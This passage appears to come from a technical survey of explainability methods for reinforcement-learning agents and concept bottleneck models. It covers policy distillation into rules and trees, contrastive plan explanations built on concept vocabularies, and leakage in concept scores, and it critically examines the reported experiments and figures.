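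The creatures keep their networks and use the formulas to retrain themselves and to teach one another. This seemed to lengthen their lives in a small world with one permitted formula, but the effect disappeared in a larger world with the full range of formulas.

### A Prolog program that outdoes its original

Garrido-Merchán copied policies into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical rules. In the first task, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could record the network's preferred action in every state and calculate each policy's score exactly.

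An algorithm then builds an ordered list of rules. At each step it adds the rule that covers the most remaining states while matching the network's action in them. For example, one rule moves the agent in direction D if the path to the key leads that way. The program applies the first rule in the list whose conditions hold. Finally, the algorithm tries adding, removing and reordering rules, and keeps a change only if it raises the score.

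With fully trained networks, six rules were enough for a perfect score in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán also stopped training 15 networks early, while they still made many mistakes. The first programs copied from these networks scored about 0.60 out of a possible 0.812. After at most two edits, 14 of the 15 programs reached the maximum and the other reached 0.811. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The edited programs agreed with the original networks only about 71% of the time, so they are a poor guide to what the networks were doing, although the programs themselves are easy to understand.

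He also calculated what each disagreement costs. The difference in score between the network's preferred actions and the program is

(1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d(s) · A(s)

with the sum over the states where the two disagree. Here d(s) is the share of its time that the network's policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. A(s) is how much better the network's action would be than the program's if the program took over afterwards. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. The formula extends the idea behind VIPER's weights, because a disagreement matters only if the state comes up often and the choice makes a difference there.

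For copies of the fully trained networks, a standard worst-case bound allowed the program's score to differ from the network's by about 990, on a task where no policy can score more than 1. The exact calculation showed that the program scored 0.073 higher. This calculation requires complete knowledge of how the environment works, which is rarely available outside small simulations.

### What the inputs allow a copy to express

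In a second experiment, Garrido-Merchán trained networks on an 8-by-8 version of a similar key-and-door game, copied them in several ways, and ran the copies on grids of other sizes without further training. Some copies had inputs that included relations such as "facing the door" or "the next step on the shortest path to the key", while others had only the row and column of each object. The table gives average scores over 15 runs.

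| Policy | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog rules, relations | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART tree, relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree, relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

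How well the copied policies handled new grids depended mainly on their inputs, and the choice between trees and rules made little difference. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" means something else on a grid of another size. Fidelity would also have been a misleading guide here, since the Prolog rules matched the network in 90.7% of states on the original grid and the relational trees in about 98.7%, yet both handled new grids equally well.

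Much of the rules' skill comes from their vocabulary, which Garrido-Merchán wrote himself. Finding "the next step on the shortest path" involves a search through the whole grid, and the experiment does not test whether the network computes anything similar. Even nine short rules need careful reading. In one published list, a rule opens the door if the agent is facing it and carrying the key, and the next rule opens it if the agent is merely facing it. The first rule is redundant, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the key matters to this decision.

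Inputs that are plain physical measurements have no such relations to exploit. On pole balancing, where the network averages about 490 points, the Prolog rules scored 76 points less than VIPER's trees and did worse in all 15 runs. Rules that test one input at a time can only mark out boxes, so they approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each of d inputs has B possible ranges, the number of boxes along such a boundary grows in proportion to B^(d−1). With 12 ranges, B^(d−1) is 1,728 for four inputs and about 36 million for eight. Real policies visit only part of this space, but the finest rule sets for LunarLander, which has eight inputs, still had about 300 rules.

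A well-chosen feature can remove the staircase. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, added the pole's angle to a multiple of its speed of rotation and called the sum "pole urgency". With this extra input, a tree at most seven levels deep balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 tests, as the network did. But the tree kept switching the direction of the force, whereas the network applied it smoothly. On a real machine this switching would cause wear, which isn't measured by a score that counts only the steps survived.

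### ReShap and its readers

Images pose the hardest problem because pixels are not concepts. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied policies for the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The policies' networks condense each screen into 16 numbers. The researchers fitted three kinds of surrogate to these numbers: decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression, which gives each action its own score. For LunarLander, they used the eight physical measurements directly.

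On the Atari games, the trees kept between 99% and 103% of the original score for two of the three training algorithms. The third algorithm's policies took the same action at every step, so any copy could match them perfectly. Linear regression failed badly on Road Runner. It outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest of 18 action numbers, although the action numbered 9 is not halfway between those numbered 8 and 10.

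On LunarLander, higher fidelity did not always mean a higher score. For one of the policies, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's score, while logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues accordingly treat the score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That is sensible if the surrogate will control the lander, but a surrogate that scores twice as much as the network plainly behaves differently from it, which is a problem for someone who wants to understand the network.

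Whether people can read these copies depends partly on what they want to know. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the tests that led a deep tree to an action can always be listed, but a person cannot work through such a tree unaided. In a drone's tree with 1,800 internal nodes, tracing a single action takes at most 15 tests, which is manageable, but nobody could hold the whole policy in mind. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. Even the nine-rule Prolog program is longer than the four clauses that Ai and colleagues' students managed to describe, and Garrido-Merchán did not test it on readers.

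Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants for a study of the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Each answered four questions. Each question gave the values of three features, such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", and asked which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

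The study's design supports little of that conclusion. It had no comparison group, unlike Hase and Bansal's tests, and participants predicted what the tree would do rather than what the network would do. The published tree is cut to three levels for legibility, but the fidelity and game scores are for the full tree. The questions are also hard to reconcile with the published tree. The tree's first split uses feature 13, which none of the questions mentions, and feature values are below 12 in the worked example but in the thousands in the questions.

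Above all, the 16 features have no names. A participant could follow the branches correctly four times without learning whether feature 12 relates to ghosts, walls or food. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using models trained on both images and text to find features that mean something to people.

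## Explaining plans in the user's own terms, from 2020

A copied policy predicts what an agent will do, but users often want to know what would have gone wrong if the agent had done something else. Answering that requires a model of each action's preconditions, effects and cost.

Planning researchers already had a way to explain the choices of agents that reason in symbols. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) starts from the fact that a user's model of the task may differ from the agent's, so a plan that is best in the agent's model can look foolish in the user's. Reciting the agent's reasoning, which the paper calls a "soliloquy", helps only someone who knows the agent's workings well. The explanation should instead correct the user's model until the plan makes sense. This early work compared optimal plans, but *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether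 explanations need optimal plans, since no algorithm can always find the best plan for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change.

Most of this research also assumed that the agent and the user describe the task in the same words. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Bridging the Gap* (2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. They allow the agent's model to be a neural network, a simulator or anything else, as long as the system can try actions in it and observe the results.

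The exchange starts when the agent presents a plan and the user proposes an alternative, called the foil. In an adapted version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to climb down, jump over the skull and go to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it does not walk left through the skull, and the system would answer that the agent can move left only when the skull is not on its left. The user might also ask why it does not attack the skull, an action the researchers imagined adding to the game. The system would answer that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500.

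Researchers call such explanations contrastive because they answer "why this and not that?" To select which kind of answer to give, the system first runs the foil in its own model and checks whether it fails or has a higher cost than the plan. If neither is true, the agent can adopt the foil.

### A symbolic model of the nearby states

The system's own model gives T(s, a), the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and C(s, a), the cost of that action. If the action is impossible or breaks a hard constraint, T(s, a) is a special failure state. Let K(s) be the set of the user's concepts that hold in s, as determined by a separate trained classifier for each concept.

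The symbolic model gives each action a counterpart ã, described entirely in the user's concepts. It is a local symbolic approximation for a region of states if, for every state s in the region and every action a,

ã(K(s)) = K(T(s, a)) and cost of ã in K(s) = C(s, a)

Like LIME's linear models, the symbolic model has to approximate the original only near the case being explained. In that region, translating a state into concepts and then predicting an action's effect must give the same result as predicting the effect first and then translating it. An action must fail in the symbolic model exactly when it fails in the original, and the symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in the region share.

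Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any finite set of states and actions. The proof gives every state its own concept, such as "being in state 4,182", which is a concept only in a technical sense. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the user's concepts will be enough.

The system looks for a single missing precondition instead of building the whole model. One is enough to show why a foil fails, and Sreedharan and colleagues stop there because social science research suggests that people prefer selective explanations.

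### Searching for a missing precondition

The search for a precondition works by elimination:

1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the foil failed. These are the candidates.
2. Sample nearby states by taking random walks from states in the plan or the foil.
3. Try the failed action in each sampled state. If it works there, cross off every candidate that is absent from that state.
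4. If no candidates remain, report that the vocabulary is incomplete. Otherwise, continue until the sampling budget runs out and return a surviving candidate.

Suppose moving left fails in a state where the skull is on the left and the character is neither on a ladder nor holding the key. The candidate preconditions are "skull not on left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". If moving left works in a sampled state where the character stands on the floor without the key, the search removes the last two and keeps "skull not on left". If the user had never mentioned skulls, no candidates would remain.

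For the 45 bank applicants whose only obstacle was their relay accounts, the search would warn the bank that its vocabulary lacks a concept, which an ordinary surrogate doesn't do. If approval is the action, the possible missing requirements are the concepts absent from these applications, "missed a payment" and "income too low". A single ordinary approved applicant rules out both, because both are absent from that application too, and the vocabulary has no other concept that could explain the rejections.

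The other 55 applicants with relay accounts would fare worse. For someone who had also missed a payment, the search could return "no missed payment" and stop, because it looks for only one missing precondition.

The warning can also fail to appear when it should, or appear when it should not. If an irrelevant concept happens to hold in every sampled state where the action works, it survives and the system offers it as the explanation. A classifier that misses a concept just once can also eliminate the right answer, making a grounding failure look like a vocabulary failure. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this with some of their less accurate classifiers, which left the list empty although the vocabulary contained the correct concept. Their reported tests always included the right concept, so they do not establish how reliably the warning appears when a concept is missing.

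### Searching for a cost

If the foil works but costs too much, the system looks for concepts that account for the expense. It uses the lowest cost of an action among all the states where a given set of concepts holds:

C_min(K, a) = min C(s, a) over states s in which every concept in K holds

This justifies statements of the form "doing a when K holds costs at least this much". At each step of the foil, the search picks the concept that gives the highest minimum cost for the action. If these minimums add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, the explanation is complete. Otherwise, the search allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on. If the whole vocabulary is not enough, the search reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

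One of the test games was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Pushing normally costs 1, but it costs 10 from certain pink cells. In an invented example, the plan costs 12 and the foil has four ordinary steps and two pushes from pink cells. With the concept "on a pink cell", the foil's minimum costs add up to 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24, which explains why the plan is better. If the vocabulary has only "next to a wall", the minimums add up to just 6, because some pushes next to walls cost 1. That total is below 12, so it doesn't explain why the plan is better.

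The system estimates each minimum from sampled states. If it never encounters a rare cheap case, the "at least" in its explanation is false.

### Common concepts and weak evidence

A surviving candidate is not necessarily a precondition, so Sreedharan and colleagues calculate how probable it is. Let p be the share of nearby states in which a concept holds. If the concept is a precondition, it must hold in every state where the action works. If it is irrelevant, they assume that it holds in those states as often as anywhere else, with probability p. With a classifier that makes no mistakes, seeing the concept in one state where the action works changes the prior probability P₀ to

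P₀ / (P₀ + p · (1 − P₀))

With a prior of 0.5, n independent states of this kind give a probability of 1/(1 + pⁿ). If the concept holds in 60% of all states, five of them raise the probability to 1/(1 + 0.6⁵), or about 0.93. If it holds in 95%, they raise it only to about 0.56, because a concept that common would probably hold in all five even if it were irrelevant.

| Share of states where the concept holds | Probability after 5 working states | Working states needed for 0.95 |
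|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.56 | 58 |
| 99.95% | 0.501 | about 5,900 |

The last row is realistic. In the Montezuma's Revenge tests, the rarest concept held in 0.05% of states, so its negation held in 99.95%. Many preconditions are negations like this, such as the absence of a skull, because the things that stop an action tend to be rare.

This explains the lowest confidence in the paper's main results, 0.511 for one Montezuma's Revenge foil. The search had found the right precondition, but that precondition was true almost everywhere. The appendix gives an average of 0.5044, also barely above 0.5, for the three foils on the same screen. That average is lower than the minimum in the main results, so the two figures cannot describe the same runs.

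The search had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples, yet confidence in the remaining one was only 0.511. That would be far too low if the vocabulary certainly contained the precondition. It is reasonable here because the true precondition might be missing, in which case a concept that holds nearly everywhere would survive whether or not it mattered. But Sreedharan and colleagues want the system to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold, and any threshold above 0.52 would have suppressed this correct explanation.

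When the classifiers are imperfect, the calculation also accounts for their error rates, and the search drops a candidate only when its probability falls below 0.01. This prevents one mistake from eliminating the right answer.

The assumption about irrelevant concepts held up fairly well in one version of Sokoban, where the frequencies differed by at most 0.018. It fails for concepts that occur together. In that version, a switch cell turns from green to pink when the player turns it on, so "the switch is on" and "the cell is pink" hold in the same states and sampling cannot distinguish them. Similarly, a TCAV vector for "CEO" also picked up pinstripes. Sreedharan and colleagues noticed that many of the concepts their participants suggested were correlated or even identical, but for simplicity they treated concepts as independent in their experiments.

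### Tests in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

The Montezuma's Revenge tests used four foils that fail, three on one screen and one on another. The researchers wrote ten concepts for each screen and added their negations, making 20 per screen. They trained the classifiers on the game's memory, using about 600 positive examples for most concepts. The classifiers' average accuracy was 99.72%.

For Sokoban, graduate students unfamiliar with the research played the game and listed concepts they considered relevant. Six students suggested 25 concepts for the version with a switch, and seven suggested 38 for the version with pink cells. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, then added the negation of each, for totals of 36 and 64. The image-based classifiers were more than 99% accurate.

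The search found the correct precondition or cost in every case, with an average confidence above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only a handful of foils, all of which they chose themselves, in deterministic games with few relevant concepts. Classifiers for concepts in a hospital or on a road would be unlikely to reach 99% so easily.

The researchers also produced the plans themselves by playing the games. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a game's rules, such as that a push requires the switch to be on, but not why a trained network chose a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model, so that a fact about the model is also a reason for the choice. They accept that if the agent reasons incorrectly, the explanation could earn it undeserved trust. The explanation would still be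 a sound account of why one plan is better than another.

### Students as judges and players

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 100 students for two studies. In one, participants compared a concept-based explanation with a plainer alternative. When a foil failed, the alternative identified the failing action and the state but gave no reason. When a foil cost too much, the alternative listed the exact cost of each step.

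Of 20 participants, 19 preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to a plain report of failure. They rated the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for completeness, and some wanted more information, such as which actions would have worked. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred explanations that used concepts according to the main results, but only 14 according to the appendix. In a two-sided test against an even split, 16 of 20 has a p-value of about 0.012 and 14 of 20 about 0.115, so only the preference for preconditions is clearly established.

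The other study measured performance. Participants had up to three minutes to solve a Sokoban puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Nobody told them this rule at the start. Whenever they tried an impossible action, they saw an explanation and had to begin again. One group read the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, based on a trained agent, that highlighted an area including the switch.

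| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation.

The precondition group finished in a third of the time, but they had more or less been given the solution, since "the switch must be on" states a rule that a highlighted switch only hints at. The study had no group without explanations, so the saliency maps may have helped, done nothing or got in the way. All the participants were students, and the study measured how well they learned the game, not how well they could predict an agent.

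### The case for a symbolic interface

In 2021, Kambhampati and colleagues, members of the same research group, developed this approach into a general argument. They consider three ways for people and AI systems to exchange information. People could learn the machine's internal representations, which they call "a rather poor way for us to design *our* future". Both sides could exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements, which would place an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people. Or the system could communicate in symbols that people already understand.

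Their conclusion does not depend on how the system works inside. A system might invent its own symbols to reason more efficiently, but there is little reason to expect them to match human ones, so it would still need an interface for people. People would use the interface to give the system advice as well as to get explanations. Telling a robot to stay out of the storage area is much easier than conveying the same wish by comparing many pairs of recorded movements.

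The claim about mental effort is plausible, but the paper argues for it without measuring effort. The Sokoban study supports it for a rule that fits in a short phrase. But in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment, students recognised the snow from highlighted patches alone. Pictures work less well for a rule about what has to happen first. Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols in addition to pictures, so the husky experiment limits their argument but doesn't refute it.

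A greater difficulty is that the interface is separate from the system's reasoning. This lets the proposal apply to any system, but it also allows unfaithful explanations. The paper describes a possible future in which AI systems have a "symbolic persona", like the one people may have developed to communicate with each other. Such a persona could be fluent and consistent while misdescribing the system. Sreedharan and colleagues reduce this danger by testing each statement against the system's model of the task. The test guards against false statements about the task but cannot establish why the system made its choice.

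Language models have made it easy to give a system an interface in words, so the argument for such an interface is less controversial than it was in 2021. Connecting the words to the system's states and decisions is harder.

Kambhampati and colleagues expect the initial vocabulary to be incomplete in most cases. They call the remedy vocabulary reconciliation, which includes adding the user's concepts to the system, correcting groundings that differ between the user and the system, and teaching the user new concepts. Most later work concerned adding the user's concepts.

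### Learning a missing concept from the user

If the search finds no precondition, the system can ask the user for another concept. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a way to check the user's answer. After the user compares two contrasting states and suggests a concept, the system keeps showing states in which the failed action works. If the concept is absent from one of them, the user picks another that is absent from the failing state but present in all the working states shown. Highlighting the parts of the screen that matter to the agent could help the user find such a concept.

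The new concept then needs a classifier, and collecting examples for it takes most of the effort. If a concept holds in 1% of states, a user would have to label about 10,000 random states to provide 100 positive examples. In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) reduce this effort by using what the user knows about causes.

Their system, PRESCA, lets users state preferences, but it has to solve the same problem. In a simple version of Minecraft, an agent must bring a ladder to a target. It can build one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to keep out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for that area. It does have the concept "has a broken ladder", and the user explains that an agent must be in the storage area to pick one up.

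PRESCA lets the agent wander at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true. The state just before that change is probably a positive example of being in the storage area. Short walks from that state provide more likely positive examples, because an agent in the storage area usually stays there for a few steps. Random states from the rest of the game are probably negative examples, since most concepts are rare. The user confirms or corrects the labels.

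The known concept may be several causal steps away from the one being learned. If the system has only the concept "has a ladder", it first trains a rough classifier for "has a broken ladder" and uses that to find the storage area. To reduce the number of labels needed, the user draws boxes around the relevant part of a few images, and the system searches for similar patches elsewhere.

| Known concept | Labels | Boxes drawn | Labels without the boxes |
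|---|---|---|---|
| Has a broken ladder | 303 | 0 | – |
| Has a ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at the target | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In all three cases, the retrained agent reached the goal on all ten maps without entering the storage area, while an agent trained only on the original reward always entered it. Soni and colleagues fixed much of the labeling in advance by setting the system to collect 100 positive and 200 negative examples for the final classifier. They did not compare the method with random sampling, so the experiment does not measure how many labels the causal knowledge saved.

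In these experiments, the user was simulated by a program that never gave a wrong label. A person might tire after 300 questions, or be unsure whether standing in the doorway counts as an example of the concept. Soni and colleagues hope to spread the effort of teaching a concept over later users, who could use it without teaching it again, but this assumes that those users would apply it to the same cases.

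PRESCA also depends on the user having the concept already, which the bank's loan officers did not.

### Questioning an agent about its actions

A user who does not know which foil to propose may prefer a description of everything an agent can do. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes how to obtain one by questioning the agent. The user supplies the concepts and the agent supplies the names of its actions, and the questioning produces a complete action model, which lists what each action requires and changes.

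Even two actions and five concepts allow 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 280 million. For each action, a concept can appear in the preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and likewise in the effects. The researchers exclude two of these nine combinations as redundant because the action would produce a condition it already requires, which leaves seven for each pair of action and concept.

The algorithm starts with an empty model and settles one detail at a time. For each detail, it builds models that differ only in that detail and uses a planning program to find a starting state and a sequence of actions for which they predict different outcomes. The agent then carries out the sequence in a simulator, and the algorithm discards any model whose prediction was wrong. For example, one model of a delivery robot might require a package to be at the truck's location before loading, and another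 might not. Asking the robot to load a package that is somewhere else shows which model is wrong.

Because the early models leave most details unspecified, rejecting one also rules out every more detailed model that could be built from it. If the agent cannot complete a sequence of actions, the algorithm finds a state in which the failed action succeeds and tests which facts must be true for it to do so.

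Verma and colleagues recovered the hidden action model in ten standard planning problems with 17 to 535 queries. They also tested two simulated games, Sokoban and a game with doors, in which the agent reported its state only as an image. With image classifiers they had written for each concept, the method found the correct models after an average of 201 and 252 queries.

They prove that the algorithm always ends with models that behave exactly like the agent's. This guarantee is stronger than the one Sreedharan and colleagues offer, but it assumes no vocabulary mismatch, i.e. that the user's concepts can express the agent's model. The search for a missing precondition can at least sometimes detect such a mismatch.

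The same researchers relaxed that assumption two years later. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, consider agents whose states contain details the user's vocabulary leaves out. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent's actions are keystrokes, and whether a keystroke works can depend on which way the hero faces, which the user's concepts do not cover.

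The method gives the agent random tasks, translates the states it passes through into the user's concepts, and removes repetitions. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, such as going from "the monster is alive and next to the hero" to "the monster is defeated". The agent is then tested on getting from one state to another, and its successes are used to infer what each capability requires.

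Some guarantees remain as long as the agent can always move between any two states that look the same to the user. A missing word for direction is harmless because the hero can turn round. But the agent cannot undo an empty battery or a door that has locked behind the hero, so lacking a word for either could be serious, as the description would show the agent as able to do something it no longer can.

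In one study, 84 people recruited online saw pairs of game states and chose the sequence that would lead from one to the other. The 43 who worked with capabilities were faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers than the 41 who worked with keystrokes. Capabilities had an advantage in this comparison, since "defeat the monster" replaces a string of keystrokes and leaves less to work out. The agents in the experiments were hand-written policies and search programs, so it is still unknown how well the method works on trained networks.

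*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the questioning to actions with uncertain outcomes. Its method first finds what each capability requires and which outcomes are possible, then estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurs.

### Concepts supplied by language and vision models

Collecting concepts and labelling hundreds of examples for each is a lot of work, much of which large pretrained models can now do. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to judge whether a named condition such as "no objects on top of the table" holds in an image. The model outputs "true", "false" or "unknown", with no need to train a separate classifier.

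The system plans with these answers and treats "unknown" as "false". That would be risky in a search for preconditions, where marking a concept as absent when it is present can eliminate the right explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues addressed this problem by measuring each classifier's error rate, which still requires some human-labelled images.

Named conditions are useful because people can inspect them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which a pretrained model identifies the objects in a picture and a program then reasons about them. When asked about an object's material, the system wrongly answered "rubber". The list of objects showed that the error occurred because the model had misidentified a green cylinder as rubber. The program works only from that list, so the mistake in it did lead to the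 wrong answer. If a model instead answers directly and writes out its reasoning, nothing guarantees that the written steps produced the answer.

Other systems use language models to write the explanation itself. *State2Explanation* (2023) learns to match an agent's states with explanations that use broader concepts than preconditions and costs, including why an action is useful. It shows these explanations to users and uses them to guide the agent's training.

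*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) combines language-model explanations with decision trees that imitate two agents, a medic and an engineer, in a simulated search and rescue mission. The trees matched between 83% and 100% of the agents' actions, depending on the agent and the behaviour. The tree for the engineer's searching was the least accurate, so explanations based on it start from the wrong action about one time in six.

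Tests of such texts should therefore check them against behaviour as well as ask whether people like them. *From Actions to Words* (2025) includes such a test for written summaries of whole policies. Participants read a summary and pick the agent it describes from three videos. The agents studied include one that pursues its goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random, so a vague summary that could fit any of them would not help participants choose.

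The most cautious design uses language models for translation but not for reasoning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language models turn a user's question into a formal query, a planner computes the answer, and a language model puts it into ordinary words. The user can then ask follow-up questions, which is not possible when an explanation offers only a single foil and a single missing precondition. Either translation can still go wrong. If the model mistranslates the question, the user receives a correct explanation of a foil they never proposed, and it may sound reasonable enough that they do not notice.

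## Networks that must decide through named concepts, from 2020

A concept bottleneck model first computes concepts that people have named, then decides from those concepts alone. Surrogates, neuron labels and plan explanations instead describe, after the fact, a network that was not built to decide this way. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another does not apply to concept bottleneck models, as long as the concepts match their names. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly found that the concepts often carry information beyond what their names suggest.

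Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea from about 2009 that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. Their model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into a list of concept scores ĉ, with one score each for concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". The second stage, f, uses only these scores to compute the answer ŷ, here a grade for the severity of arthritis. A designer can give almost any network this form by making one layer have one position per concept and training each position to match its concept. This requires training pictures that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

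### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. In the independent scheme, g learns to recognise the concepts in the pictures, and f learns the answer from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's scores, including its mistakes. In the joint scheme, both stages learn at once by minimising

error in the answer + λ · error in the concepts

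A small λ lets the network bend the concepts if that improves its answers.

They tested the schemes on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts that radiologists use, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on grades from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
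| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the x-rays, a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the training scheme.

Requiring a network to decide through named concepts can also make it less dependent on a picture's background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. In the test, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the training pictures showed it against many backgrounds, and the joint model was less likely to link the concept to any one of them.

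### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" a bottleneck model reports is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that one score, and f recalculates the grade from the corrected list. An ordinary network can't be corrected as cleanly using a concept vector, because it is unclear how to change one concept in the activation without disturbing others.

Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, since its second stage was trained on true concepts. A correction changes the model's information about the patient, so it can improve the predicted grade even if the concept is a symptom, such as swelling, that does not cause arthritis.

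On the bird data, corrections also raised accuracy substantially, although it took several of them. This result makes the method look better than it is, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. Supplying the "true" concepts therefore means supplying the standard description of the species, which is close to supplying the answer.

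A joint x-ray model with λ set to 0.01 made slightly larger errors when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. Its second stage had evidently been using the predicted scores for information other than the concepts.

### Leakage

The bottleneck's score for a concept such as "missed a payment" is usually a fraction, which can carry extra information. In a smaller, invented version of the bank's problem, the bottleneck has only this concept and the network decides 100 applications.

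| Applicants | Number | Missed a payment? | Concept score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | No | 0.10 | Approve |
| With relay accounts | 20 | No | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Late payers | 20 | Yes | 0.90 | Refuse |

The score is right for all 100 applicants when rounded to 0 or 1, so the bank would report perfect concept accuracy. But the second stage refuses everyone who scores above 0.2, which singles out the relay accounts even though the vocabulary has no concept for them. With rounded scores, the second stage could not separate the first two groups and would match at most 80 of the 100 decisions.

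Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, in bits, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the fractional score. Among the 80 applicants with no missed payment, 20 are refused, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty for each. The late payers leave none, so the average over all 100 is 0.65 bits. The fractional score removes all of it, and the leakage is 0.65 bits. Someone who knew nothing about an applicant would start with 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so two-thirds of what the score reveals about the decision has nothing to do with missed payments.

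Leakage also makes manual correction unreliable. If a loan officer replaces the 0.30 with the true value of 0, the network approves the loan, even though its reading of the concept was already correct.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the effect by training x-ray models with a single concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, while a joint model limited to that concept had an error of 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the first joint model's score for its single concept must have contained most of the information that the other nine would have added. An independently trained model with the single concept had an error of 0.79, about the same as the predictor given the true value.

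Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe scheme. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the problem also arises without joint training. They used the sequential scheme, in which the first stage learns its concepts before any training on the final task. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every picture, so the second stage should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

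The score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Sevens and zeros lie at different distances, so the score carries some information about which digit the picture shows, and the second stage learned to use it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leak information in this way. A useful concept score is therefore poor evidence that the concept itself matters to the decision.

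### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50%, as it should, on artificial tasks whose concepts carried no information about the answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that rounding makes predictions less accurate on real tasks. It also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". One compromise is to run the first stage several times with random parts switched off, round each result, and average the decisions.

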